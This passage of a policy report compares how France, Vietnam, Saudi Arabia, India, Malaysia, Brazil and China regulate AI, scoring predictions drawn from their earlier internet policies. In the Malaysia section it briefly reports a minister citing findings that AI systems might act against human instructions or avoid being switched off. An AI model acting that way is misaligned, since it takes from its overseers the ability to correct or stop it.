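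Copyright is a better test, because the two aims conflict there. A culturist government would make AI companies pay authors, while a neo-mercantilist one would let its own company train cheaply. In 2024 the French competition authority fined Google €250 million, partly for using news publishers' content to train its chatbot without telling them. French publishers and authors sued Meta in 2025 for training on their books. Both targets are American, so either aim could explain both cases. In December 2025 French senators introduced a bill that would require an AI company to prove it had not used a protected work if there were signs that it had. The bill also covered the French company Mistral, so it is the strongest evidence of culturism in French AI policy, though the government did not propose it.

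### Vietnam's internet rules

Lovelock describes Vietnamese draft rules of the 1990s that required internet providers and their customers to register with the telecommunications authority. Providers also had to give the interior ministry technical details to help it police the network. Besides its clause on traditions and moral values, the draft included two political grounds for control, banning material that threatened national security or public order. Officials were especially worried about websites run by Vietnamese opposition groups abroad.

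Decree 72 of 2013 kept the same combination. It banned online material that opposed the state or damaged national customs, and it required social networks and general news sites to keep at least one server in Vietnam. The stated purpose of the server requirement was to let officials inspect the servers, though it could also have helped domestic hosting companies.

### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam passed its AI law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Article 4 of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires AI activities to respect ethical standards and "Vietnamese cultural values". Article 5 commits the state to preserving national cultural identity. Article 7 forbids fake content that could seriously endanger national security or social order. It also forbids using AI for purposes that other laws prohibit, so bans in those laws on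 content that damages national customs extend to AI.

The law has approval duties, but they depend on how people use a system:

- The provider decides whether its system is low, medium or high risk. Medium risk covers systems that people could mistake for a human, or whose output they could mistake for human work, so many general chatbots would probably fall there.
- For a medium-risk or high-risk system, the provider must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before putting it into service.
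- A high-risk system must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the law's requirements. For some listed systems a registered outside body must do this, and for the rest the provider may do it alone.

Nobody may use a high-risk system without a positive assessment, so the assessment requirement resembles a licence for those systems. But it applies only to finished systems, such as a tool for diagnosing patients. The company that trained the underlying model needs no permission to release it. The notification duty is a form of registration.

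The government listed 46 high-risk systems in Decision 33, in force since 15 August 2026. *List of high-risk artificial intelligence systems promulgated* (Nguyen, 2026) names the fields as education, ethnic and religious affairs, healthcare, banking, transport and justice. Including ethnic and religious affairs fits the culturist label, although a government may also watch religious groups for political reasons. Most of the listed systems concern transport, according to *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (Viet Nam News, 2026). Morrison Foerster notes that systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in education, healthcare and banking.

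Vietnam took many of the concepts in its AI law from the EU AI Act, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*. The risk levels, conformity assessments and labels for AI-generated media all have European counterparts, but Vietnam added the clauses on Vietnamese culture and languages.

The chapter on infrastructure has "national AI sovereignty" in its title and is more neo-mercantilist. It gives priority to Vietnamese and minority-language models, but also to computer hardware, semiconductors and domestic technology. The state will offer computing power, shared data and its language models as public services, and small firms can get vouchers to use them. A new fund will support infrastructure, research, AI companies and training. The law sets no amounts, so it is impossible to tell from the text whether language or industry will get more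 money.

Vietnam's data rules have similar aims. Since 2022, Vietnamese companies have had to store certain user data inside the country, and foreign ones must do so if the police ministry orders it. Under the AI law, important applications in essential sectors must run on national AI infrastructure. The prime minister will also list data sets for AI development, with culture and the Vietnamese language among the priorities. Storing data in Vietnam makes it easier for the state to inspect and also brings business to local data centres, so it is unclear from these rules which aim comes first.

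### From a single filter to data embassies

Saudi Arabia opened the internet to the public in 1999 and sent all international traffic through filters at a state research centre in Riyadh. A 2001 cabinet resolution banned material that offended Islam or public decency or was hostile to the state. In 2002 the Harvard researchers Jonathan Zittrain and Benjamin Edelman tested about 60,000 web pages through the Saudi system and found more than 2,000 blocked. Many were pornographic, and others concerned religion, humour or women's rights. A 2007 law set prison terms of up to five years for online material that harms public order, religious values or public morals. This record is why Saudi Arabia is firmly classed as culturist.

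Saudi Arabia's AI policy looks quite different from its internet regulation. In May 2025 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain immediately announced that it was buying 18,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips and planned to buy several hundred thousand more over five years. Like G42 in the Emirates, it accepted American security and reporting conditions to get the chips. In November 2025 it agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI, the American developer of Grok.

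Humain also has a culturist product. In August 2025 it released a chatbot based on ALLaM, the national data authority's Arabic model, and advertised the chatbot's knowledge of Arabic dialects and grounding in Islamic culture. A foreign chatbot might answer religious questions in ways that Saudi clerics would reject. Saudi Arabia once blocked such material, so it has a reason to offer an alternative.

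The draft Global AI Hub Law, which the Saudi telecommunications regulator published in April 2025, is the clearest sign that Saudi Arabia aims to be a gateway. It would let foreign governments and companies keep data in the kingdom under foreign law. Under the strongest arrangement, a foreign state would have exclusive use of a data centre with protections like those of an embassy. Under the weakest, a Saudi provider would host foreign customers' data under the law of a country approved by the Saudi government. Saudi Arabia had previously put all foreign traffic through one filter, but the draft would exempt some servers on its soil from Saudi law.

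But the proposal concerns foreign customers' data and would not remove the filters for people in Saudi Arabia. The kingdom may therefore be keeping a culturist policy for its residents while adding a gateway policy for foreign business, much as the Emirates did with Dubai Internet City.

Domestic politics may explain the change. The Vision 2030 plan of 2016 made attracting investment and relying less on oil central aims. The government curbed the religious police that year, lifted a ban on internet calls in 2017 and allowed cinemas to reopen in 2018. National priorities had therefore shifted several years before Humain existed, which a forecast based on evidence from before 2015 would have missed.

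### What models say and what they can do

A rule against insulting a religion limits what a model says, whereas a rule that developers must test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks concerns what a model can do. The two can be almost unrelated, because a model that never offends anyone might still help a criminal break into a hospital's computers.

| Country | Rules on what models say | Rules on what models can do |
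|---|---|---|
| France | National limits on hate speech; EU labels for deepfakes and a ban on some sexual content | EU duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Vietnam | Respect for cultural values; bans on some fake content; labels | Human control and incident reports for AI systems, but no tests tied to a model's capabilities |
| Saudi Arabia | General laws on religion and morals; voluntary AI principles | No binding rule identified |

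All three countries have adopted rules on speech to protect national values, but France's rules on dangerous capabilities come from the EU, and the French government argued for weaker ones. Someone who knew only that France was a culturist state would not have predicted those rules.

Vietnam's law does include rules relevant to alignment. People must be able to control AI systems and intervene in their decisions, and it is illegal to disable the means of doing so. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. These duties also apply to foreign companies that serve Vietnam. However, the law does not require developers to look for dangerous abilities before release, so officials may learn of one only after it has caused harm. The law also exempts AI used solely for defence or security.

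### How the culturist predictions scored

These scores are this report's own.

| Outcome | France | Vietnam | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Half-hit: French-language AI is one funded goal among several | Half-hit: language models share priority with hardware and domestic firms | Half-hit: Arabic models share priority with data centres for foreign customers |
| Compute | Half-hit: Lucie used a general public supercomputer | Half-hit: language models are part of a general public scheme | Half-hit: the company that runs ALLaM also sells computing to others |
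| Licensing | Miss: no binding rule limits AI output to protect French culture | Hit: binding law applies cultural values and older content bans to AI | Half-hit: AI principles that mention cultural values are voluntary |
| Total | 1 out of 3 | 2 out of 3 | 1.5 out of 3 |

The culturist label scored 4.5 out of 9, and six of the nine results are half-hits for having a national-language programme or giving it some computing power. These half-hits are weak evidence because Singapore and the Emirates also fund national-language models, and any country whose language American models serve poorly might do so for commercial reasons.

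France's miss is the most debatable score. The new EU ban on sexual content protects morals in a broad sense, but its main purpose is to protect victims. French cultural policy has concentrated on the books and articles used to train models, while the scoring table covers only what models produce. France would have scored half a point for the senators' bill if the table had counted copyright.

The second-best labels did about as well. France scores 1.5 points out of 3 as a neo-mercantilist state. It backs Mistral but also courts foreign investors, it supports a European chip designer but doesn't discourage purchases from Nvidia, and the EU's notification duty treats all firms alike. Vietnam also scores 1.5 on that label, for similar reasons. Saudi Arabia's second label is developmentalist, and it scores half a point for strategy, the only outcome with enough evidence to score. The gateway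 label, which was not one of its two, would score half a point for strategy and a full point for compute. Licensing can't be scored on that label because no thorough search has confirmed that the kingdom has no licence or registration duty.

### Links to the internet years

In France, the cultural lobby is the best candidate for a link between internet regulation and AI regulation. Authors' and publishers' organisations supported the 2009 anti-piracy law and now campaign for payment from AI companies. Their campaign could be good evidence of the lobbying channel, but it concerns copyright, where France scored no point. Under the rules set in advance, it therefore can't count as carry-over.

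Vietnam shows a stronger link between its internet rules and its AI law. The ministry that ran internet policy in 2013 merged into the Ministry of Science and Technology in March 2025, nine months before the AI law passed, so the link passes the hoop test on timing. The AI law's demand for respect for cultural values also resembles the wording of the 1990s draft. But that phrase is too common to prove borrowing, the law refers to other prohibitions without naming any internet rule, and control of online content went to the culture ministry in the merger. The correct prediction on licensing in Vietnam may therefore reflect carry-over from internet regulation. Drafting records that mentioned the earlier decrees would confirm it.

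In Saudi Arabia, the same institution regulated both the internet and foreign data, but with different aims. The telecommunications regulator took charge of the national internet filter and spent years blocking foreign material. It later drafted a law on hosting foreign data that would encourage foreigners to store their data in the country.

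## Did developmentalist states put growth before control?

Of the three countries labelled developmentalist, only India has openly put off binding AI rules for the sake of growth. Malaysia and Brazil have no general AI law either, but both have been trying to pass one. India also supplies subsidised chips on a scale the other two have not attempted.

### India's internet before 2015

India's state-owned overseas telephone company opened the country's first public internet service in August 1995 and kept a monopoly until 1998, when the government let private providers in. From 2002, telephone companies paid part of their revenue into a fund for rural connections. In 2011 the cabinet approved a fibre network to reach 250,000 village councils, although construction fell years behind. India counts as developmentalist because most of its internet policy was about access and was led by the state.

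India's Parliament passed the Information Technology Act of 2000 mainly to help electronic commerce, by giving digital records and signatures legal force. Section 79 also protected internet companies from liability for what their users posted, if the companies had not known about it or had taken due care. The protection was weak at first. In 2004 Delhi police arrested Avnish Bajaj, the head of the auction site Baazee.com, after a user offered an obscene video for sale there.

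India's Parliament widened platforms' protection from liability for users' posts in 2008, but the same amendment let the government order websites blocked. Rules added in 2011 gave companies 36 hours to act on a complaint. Platforms could therefore grow without checking every post, as long as they removed material when told to.

### Subsidised chips

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 and budgeted 104 billion rupees (then about $1.25 billion) for it over five years. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) cites an estimate that computing subsidies take more than 40 per cent of the budget.

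Data-centre companies, rather than the government, buy most of the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. The companies bid to supply them, and the lowest bid for each type sets its price. The government pays part of the bill for approved users. The average lowest bid after three rounds was nearly Rs 115 per GPU-hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Users pay about Rs 65 on average, which is less than a dollar, so the subsidy covers roughly 43 per cent. For Nvidia's H100, a common choice for training large models, the lowest bid was around Rs 140, and the price to users in July 2025 was Rs 92, according to Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*.

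By March 2026 the pool held 38,231 GPUs. IANS (2026) reported 190 approved projects, including 78 from government bodies, 76 from start-ups and small firms, and 27 from universities and researchers. By August there were 237 projects with a combined 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

That is a small amount, since the whole pool could supply 9.3 million GPU-hours in about ten days. The figure probably leaves out the largest users, since in 2025 the government promised Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up, 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours.

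Officials and companies disagree about whether India has too many chips or too few. A senior official told Business Standard in October 2026 that uptake was too low. Two weeks later, founders and investors complained in Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) that deliveries took three or four months. They may be describing different markets, because the founders were mostly ordering chips commercially, while the public pool lends them to approved projects.

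The government is now changing the terms. It will buy five years' use of 10,000 new GPUs in advance, and it is likely to encourage suppliers to sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates. Ministers have also promised more than they have delivered. In February 2026 the IT minister said India would add 20,000 GPUs in a week (Republic World, 2026), but the total a junior minister gave parliament five weeks later was still about 38,000.

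Sahdev argues that the mission should be paying for good data in India's many languages instead of computing, because computing gets cheaper every year without public help and nobody else will collect the data. The long waits for chips count against this argument, at least in the short run, because lower prices in three years won't help a start-up that needs to train a model now.

The official case for the subsidy is developmentalist. India's Press Information Bureau says that limited access to computing had confined AI development to a few large institutions. But the mission also has a neo-mercantilist side. It supports 20 Indian foundation models (general models that developers adapt to many tasks), and the government told parliament that its AI and chip programmes would reduce dependence on overseas technologies. The state is also to take 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam in return for subsidised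 computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*. That stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million at the reported valuation of $1.5 billion.

### The March 2024 advisory

India came closest to model licensing in March 2024, when the IT ministry told platforms to get permission before offering some AI models to the public. It dropped the demand two weeks later.

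- **23 February:** Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, accused Google of breaking India's rules for online platforms. Google's Gemini chatbot had told a user that some experts described Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies as fascist.
- **1 March:** The ministry sent platforms an advisory. They needed the government's "explicit permission" before making "unreliable" or under-tested models available to Indian users. They also had to warn users that the models made mistakes, label generated media, prevent bias and threats to elections, and report back within 15 days.
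- **4 March:** After start-up founders and investors objected, Chandrasekhar wrote on social media that only large platforms would need permission. The advisory itself contained no such exemption.
- **15 March:** The ministry issued a new advisory that replaced the first. It removed the permission and the report, and kept the warnings and labels.

The first advisory was not legally a licence. The IT Act gave the ministry no clear power to license AI models, and the advisory set out no application form, criteria or deadline for a decision. Platforms still had reason to take it seriously, because the ministry had said that those who ignored the rules could face prosecution. The wording was also so broad that an official could have called any language model unreliable, since they all make mistakes.

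The government was worried about speech. A national election was due to begin in April, and the advisory did not require developers to test for dangerous abilities such as helping with a cyberattack. The government reversed itself when technology companies complained, which is some evidence for the developmentalist label. But officials may also have written the advisory in a hurry and found that they could not administer it.

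### Guidelines, a summit and a three-hour deadline

India's IT ministry published the voluntary India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint", which puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when other things are equal. The drafting committee concluded that India did not yet need a separate AI law and could handle most harms under existing laws. It recommended a coordinating group of ministries, a national database of AI incidents and a larger role for the new AI Safety Institute.

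India hosted the fourth global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than eighty countries, including the United States and China, signed its voluntary declaration, much of which was about sharing AI's benefits widely. India's budget that month offered foreign cloud companies a tax exemption until 2047 on services they sell abroad from Indian data centres, which suggests that the government was not intent on replacing foreign suppliers.

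India put growth before control for model developers, but not for the content people publish using their models. Under the February 2026 amendment to its platform rules, companies must label AI-generated media and remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order, down from 36.

### Malaysia's promise not to censor

In 1996 Malaysia launched the Multimedia Super Corridor, a strip of land about 15 kilometres wide and 50 long running south from central Kuala Lumpur. Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad wanted it to help make Malaysia a developed country by 2020. Qualifying companies received a ten-point Bill of Guarantees, which included tax breaks, freedom to hire foreign staff, full foreign ownership and no censorship of the internet. In 1998 Parliament repeated the no-censorship promise in a communications law.

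For a decade, Malaysia's government mostly kept its promise not to block websites, but it had other ways to control speech. In 2003 police raided Malaysiakini, an independent news site, and seized its computers. In 2008 the communications regulator ordered internet providers to block the political blog Malaysia Today, but reversed the order within weeks. In 2011 the regulator had them block ten file-sharing sites.

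The Bill of Guarantees reads like a gateway policy, because nearly every item in it was meant to attract foreign companies. Malaysia is classed as developmentalist more because of what the state spent at home. In 2008, for example, it agreed to pay RM2.4 billion towards an RM11.3 billion fibre network for households and businesses.

The promise not to censor has since lost much of its meaning. Large social media and messaging services have needed a licence since January 2025, and the Online Safety Act came into force a year later. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Regional Round-Up* (2026), the regulator has been consulting on codes under the act for managing risks and protecting children. In January 2026 the regulator also blocked the Grok chatbot for about two weeks after users used it to make sexual images of real people.

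### Johor's data centres and the chip permit

Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had almost no large data centres in 2021. It now has one of the biggest clusters in Southeast Asia. Singapore had paused new construction in 2019 because data centres were using so much of its electricity, and Johor offered cheaper land and power. Investors include Microsoft and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. But Johor rejected nearly 30 per cent of applications over a few months in 2024 to protect its supplies of water and power.

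The boom brought Malaysia the same trouble with American chips that Singapore had, because the servers in Singapore's fraud case had gone on to Malaysia. On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export, transship or move American high-performance AI chips through the country. These chips were not on Malaysia's list of strategic goods, so the ministry relied on a catch-all section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010. That section requires companies to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping an unlisted item if they know, or have reason to suspect, that someone will misuse it.

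Malaysia's permit covers chips leaving the country or passing through it. It does not limit who can use chips that stay, so when it was introduced a Chinese company could still rent them in Johor. The rule therefore addressed an American concern about smuggling with little harm to the data-centre business. Here Malaysia went further than Singapore, which had declined to write American restrictions into its own law.

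Subsidised computing for Malaysians is at an earlier stage. Gobind Singh Deo, the digital minister, told parliament in October 2026 that the government planned a "sovereign AI cloud" under the 2027 budget, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*. He added that Malaysia would stay open to international trade and cross-border cooperation.

### Malaysia's AI bill

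Malaysia has relied on sector-specific laws and, since September 2024, voluntary AI guidelines. In November 2025 the government was in the final phase of drafting a binding AI law, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill imminent* (2025). In spring 2026 KPMG (2026) expected the bill to reach the cabinet by the middle of the year. The National AI Office held a public consultation in July, and by October the minister expected to present the bill early in 2027, The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reported.

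The July consultation paper describes a central AI authority that would work with existing regulators. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), the paper sets out three levels of risk. Systems built or used with intent to cause harm would be illegal, those that create a risk of harm without that intent would be high risk, and those with no foreseeable material harm would be low risk.

The middle level could be very wide. The four basic kinds of harm are death, injury, unlawful loss of liberty and a breach of any written law. A general chatbot can defame someone or copy a protected text, so it might qualify as high risk on the last ground alone. The practical effect would depend largely on the duties the authority set for each class of system. Baker McKenzie (2026) lists risk assessment, documentation, human oversight and monitoring among the likely duties, and its summary does not mention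 a requirement to get permission before release.

Some of the proposals are directly relevant to AI alignment. Developers and the organisations that use their systems would have to report incidents, including near misses. Gobind has told parliament that AI systems might act against human instructions or avoid being switched off, citing reports by Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. Few ministers in countries without a frontier developer have given this risk as a reason for a law. The government is also setting up an AI safety institute for research and testing, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026).

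### Brazil from protected computers to the Marco Civil

In 1984, Brazil's Congress passed a law reserving the small-computer market for Brazilian-owned companies for eight years, which gave legal force to a policy that officials had followed since the 1970s. Domestic manufacturers multiplied, but their customers paid more than buyers abroad and got older technology, and smuggling thrived. The reserve ended in 1992.

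Internet policy took a different direction in 1995, when the government refused to let the state telephone company monopolise consumer access and created a steering committee on which companies, academics and civic groups sat beside officials. Later governments cut taxes on cheap computers and paid for public internet centres. Under the National Broadband Plan of 2010, they revived the state company Telebras to sell network capacity wholesale and arranged for telephone companies to offer a basic connection for R$35 a month.

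The immediate cause of President Rousseff's 2013 proposal for compulsory local data storage was Edward Snowden's leak of documents showing that American intelligence was spying on her communications, although the proposal also looked like a return to protectionism. The government put the storage clause into a bill on internet rights, then removed it in March 2014 to get the bill through the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies.

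The bill became the Marco Civil, Brazil's basic internet law, the following month. It protected privacy and required network operators to treat all traffic equally. It generally made platforms liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order, a protection that the Supreme Court narrowed in 2025. The law's main aim was arguably to protect rights, which none of the five styles covers. Brazil's label therefore depends mostly on its spending on access.

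### Brazil's AI plan and its stalled bill

Brazil's national AI plan, announced in July 2024, sets aside R$23 billion up to 2028. About R$13.8 billion is for business innovation and R$5.8 billion is for infrastructure and research, including a supercomputer that the government hopes will rank among the world's five most powerful. Public supercomputing in Brazil has mainly served researchers. A little over R$1 billion is for training people in AI. The plan promises wider use of AI in health, farming and public services, but it also refers to technological autonomy and funds models in Portuguese.

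The Senate approved Bill 2338/2023, a general AI law, in December 2024. Under the Senate's text, the developer of a general-purpose system would first assess how risky it was. If the model posed a systemic risk, the developer would have several duties before releasing it in Brazil:

- describe the model and document the tests used to find and manage foreseeable risks;
- record the risks that it could not remove;
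- use only lawfully collected training data, and publish a summary of it.

The developer would do this work itself without waiting for approval, so the bill would not require a licence for general-purpose models. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. The data protection authority would coordinate enforcement, with fines of up to R$50 million or 2 per cent of a company's revenue in Brazil. Another clause would make AI developers pay copyright holders (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*).

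The bill reached the Chamber in 2025 and was still there in November 2026. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because deputies were still rewriting the text and needed a deal with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The vote was postponed again in July, until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026).

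Other technology bills advanced while this one remained pending. A Chamber committee approved a consumer-rights bill that includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The full Chamber has finished voting on a bill on competition in digital markets.

Brazil does have narrower binding rules on AI. Its electoral court, for example, banned deepfakes from campaigns in 2024 and requires labels on other AI-generated campaign material.

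### How the developmentalist predictions scored

These scores are this report's own.

| Outcome | India | Malaysia | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Half-hit: cheap access shares first place with Indian model builders | Half-hit: growth at home shares first place with attracting foreign data centres | Half-hit: wider use shares first place with support for Brazilian firms |
| Compute | Hit: many kinds of user get subsidised chips | Half-hit: the public AI cloud is only a plan | Half-hit: public machines mainly serve researchers |
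| Licensing | Hit: no general AI law, and officials cite growth | Half-hit: no general AI law, but ministers want one | Half-hit: no general AI law, because Congress has not agreed on one |
| Total | 2.5 out of 3 | 1.5 out of 3 | 1.5 out of 3 |

The developmentalist label scored 5.5 out of 9. Malaysia's strategy was the hardest outcome to judge. The National AI Office's *National AI Action Plan 2030* was a preliminary draft when it went out for comment in late 2025, so it can get at most half a point. Because the largest sums in Malaysian AI come from foreign data-centre companies, a stricter scorer could call it a gateway strategy and give it no points.

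The three countries together score 4 out of 9 on their second-best labels. India and Brazil each score 1 out of 3 as neo-mercantilist states, because both support national firms and domestic chip-making while welcoming foreign chips, and neither makes developers register their models. Malaysia scores 2 as a gateway state, more than it does on its first label. It gets half a point for strategy, a full point for having no licence or registration duty, and half a point for compute. It gets only half a point for compute because it accepts American conditions but has also agreed to pay the British company Arm $250 million for designs that Malaysian firms can use to make their own chips.

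### What survived from the internet years

India has the best link between the two periods. The department that administered the IT Act before 2015 became the ministry that runs the IndiaAI Mission, sent both advisories and published the 2025 guidelines, so the link passes the hoop test. The ministry has also reused its platform rules for AI, but to control content, whereas India's points are for access and growth.

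The guidelines come closer to the right aim when they recommend delivering AI through India's digital public infrastructure, such as the Aadhaar identity system, which dates from 2009. This is an official lesson about spreading technology widely, but Aadhaar is an identity programme, not an internet rule. India's two hits are therefore possible carry-over and stay out of the main count.

The agency that ran Malaysia's Multimedia Super Corridor still exists. In 2022 it replaced the corridor scheme with Malaysia Digital, which kept a revised Bill of Guarantees for technology companies. The offer to foreign investors therefore survived, which would be a strong case of carry-over if Malaysia were a gateway state, but this is little evidence about spreading access at home.

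Brazil's data protection authority was created after 2014, so it cannot connect the AI bill to earlier internet policy. The national science fund, which supplies much of the money for the AI plan, dates from 1969. But it belongs to the history of Brazilian industrial policy, so it is at most weak evidence for the neo-mercantilist label.

### Why the binding rules are late

None of the three countries hosts a frontier model developer, which might explain why they lack these laws, whatever their style of internet regulation. A government has less reason to hurry with rules for companies based elsewhere, and it may doubt that they would comply.

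But Vietnam, South Korea and the EU are in the same position and have passed general AI laws. The Malaysian and Brazilian bills would also cover foreign systems used in those countries, so their drafters evidently think such rules are worth having.

The developmental style does not explain the delay much better. If it did, officials in all three countries should cite growth as the reason to wait, but only India's do. Malaysia's bill has fallen behind schedule during drafting and consultation. An election and a disagreement between the two houses of Congress delayed Brazil's bill, though companies that fear its cost may have made agreement harder.

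The lack of a general law is also weak evidence in itself. If three in four countries had no such law, regardless of their internet style, all three developmentalist states would lack one by chance 42 per cent of the time.

The lack of a frontier developer may affect what the rules cover more than when governments adopt them. India's advisory and platform rules deal with content, and Malaysia's proposed risk levels depend on the harm a system might do in use. Brazil's bill is the exception, because it would require developers to test the most capable models before release. A new Congress takes office in February 2027. If deputies weaken the testing requirement and say they are protecting growth, the developmentalist label will have predicted Brazil better than its present score suggests.

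## Did neo-mercantilist states use AI policy to build national industries?

China and South Korea, the two countries labelled neo-mercantilist, both spend heavily on their own AI companies. China also steers buyers away from American chips, while South Korea imports them in large numbers. China's filing system for AI services gives Chinese models an advantage, but its main purpose is to control what people can read and say online.

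### China's internet rules before 2015

Under rules issued in early 1996, only China's Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications could operate international internet links. Lovelock reports that companies wanting to sell access or content had to apply to the ministry's local branch for a licence, and that most of them worked as the ministry's agents. Users had to register with the police, unless they worked for a foreign company and went online through its own network.

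In September 2000 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued measures on internet information services. Commercial websites needed a licence, while non-commercial ones only had to file their details with the authorities. The measures banned nine kinds of content on both, including anything that subverted state power, harmed the nation's honour or was obscene. Commercial sites also needed official consent before taking on foreign partners, and later rules capped foreign ownership of most such businesses at half.

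Other policies were more plainly industrial. In 2003 the government ordered makers of wireless devices to use a Chinese encryption standard called WAPI, which foreign firms could adopt only by working with designated Chinese companies. It shelved the order in 2004 after American objections. In 2009 it had China Mobile, the largest mobile operator, build its 3G network on a standard developed in China. That year it also blocked Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, which left Chinese companies with much less foreign competition.

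In 2014 the State Council put the Cyberspace Administration of China in charge of online content nationwide. President Xi Jinping chaired the Communist Party group that oversaw it.

### From website rules to AI rules

The Cyberspace Administration went on to write most of China's binding rules on AI, usually with other ministries. Each built on earlier ones:

- 2022: Rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in a feed, created a registry of algorithms. They name the 2000 measures as one of their legal foundations.
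- 2023: Interim measures on generative AI required some providers to carry out a security assessment and to file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. The duty applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase from a 2018 rule on forums, blogs and chat groups. It means roughly that people could use the service to influence or organise others.
- 2025: Providers had to start labelling AI-generated content in September. These labels drove a rise in enforcement the following year, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026).
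- 2026: Rules on AI companions took effect on 15 July. They require safety assessments and measures against addiction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

Chinese regulators write a narrow rule for each new technology instead of one general AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this the "small-incision" approach. *China AI Note* (Duan, 2026), by a Beijing lawyer, lists the oldest of these rules, the internet information services measures, among the binding rules that still apply to AI.

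### What a company must do before launch

The 2023 measures cover most chatbots open to the Chinese public. A company that has built its own model goes through roughly these steps:

1. It checks its training data and tests the model's answers. A 2024 technical document tells companies to reject a data source if more than 5 per cent of a sample is illegal or harmful. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions. It must also refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of acceptable ones, some of them about Chinese politics and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid every sensitive subject.
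2. It files twice. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that the algorithm filing goes to the central regulator and the generative AI filing to the provincial one.
3. It waits while officials review the file, and they may test the service themselves. Beijing's city government offers companies one-to-one guidance and has cut the average wait to two months, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).
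4. After launch, it displays the model's name and filing number in the product.

A company that merely connects its app to a model already on file has a lighter duty and registers with the local office.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and another 955 apps or features had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. The regulator therefore accepted 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. It doesn't publish how many it rejected.

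### Is filing a licence?

In practice, companies wait for the regulator to accept their generative AI filing before they launch, although filing is legally a form of registration. Baidu opened its Ernie chatbot to the general public only on 31 August 2023, when the first group of companies received clearance. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) classes filing as a "business registration requirement", and the 2022 rules let a company file its algorithm up to ten working days after launch.

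China in effect licenses AI services for the public, but not AI models. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could train a very capable model, and a factory could use it, without filing under those measures. Officials also look mainly at the content a service produces. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao describes the earlier regulations as focused on content safety, algorithms and data protection.

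The system favours Chinese companies in practice. Under the 2024 technical document, providers who built on another company's model had to choose one already on file, a rule that shuts out unfiled American models. But filing is only part of the reason these models are absent, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China.

Foreign companies can sell AI features in China, and a Chinese developer may gain a large customer when they do. Apple completed filing for its AI features on tablets and laptops in November 2026, according to a headline linked from Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Alibaba's chairman said in 2025 that Apple had chosen Alibaba's AI for phones sold in China.

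### Huawei, Nvidia and the state data centres

China's support for domestic chips is older than its AI rules. In 2014 the government set up a national fund to invest in chip companies, and in 2024 it added a third round of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips, but Huawei has had trouble making enough of them, partly because American restrictions limit China's access to chipmaking equipment.

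During 2025 Chinese officials increasingly pressed companies to stop buying from Nvidia. In July the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to cancel orders for another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. By November the government had reportedly banned foreign AI chips from new data centres that received state money, and told builders to remove any already installed in projects less than 30 per cent complete.

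Much of the Chinese state's influence comes from planning and paying for data centres. A 2022 programme called "East Data, West Computing" set up eight national hubs and directed much of the new construction to inland regions with cheap electricity. Some local governments later cut power bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, which need more electricity to do the same work.

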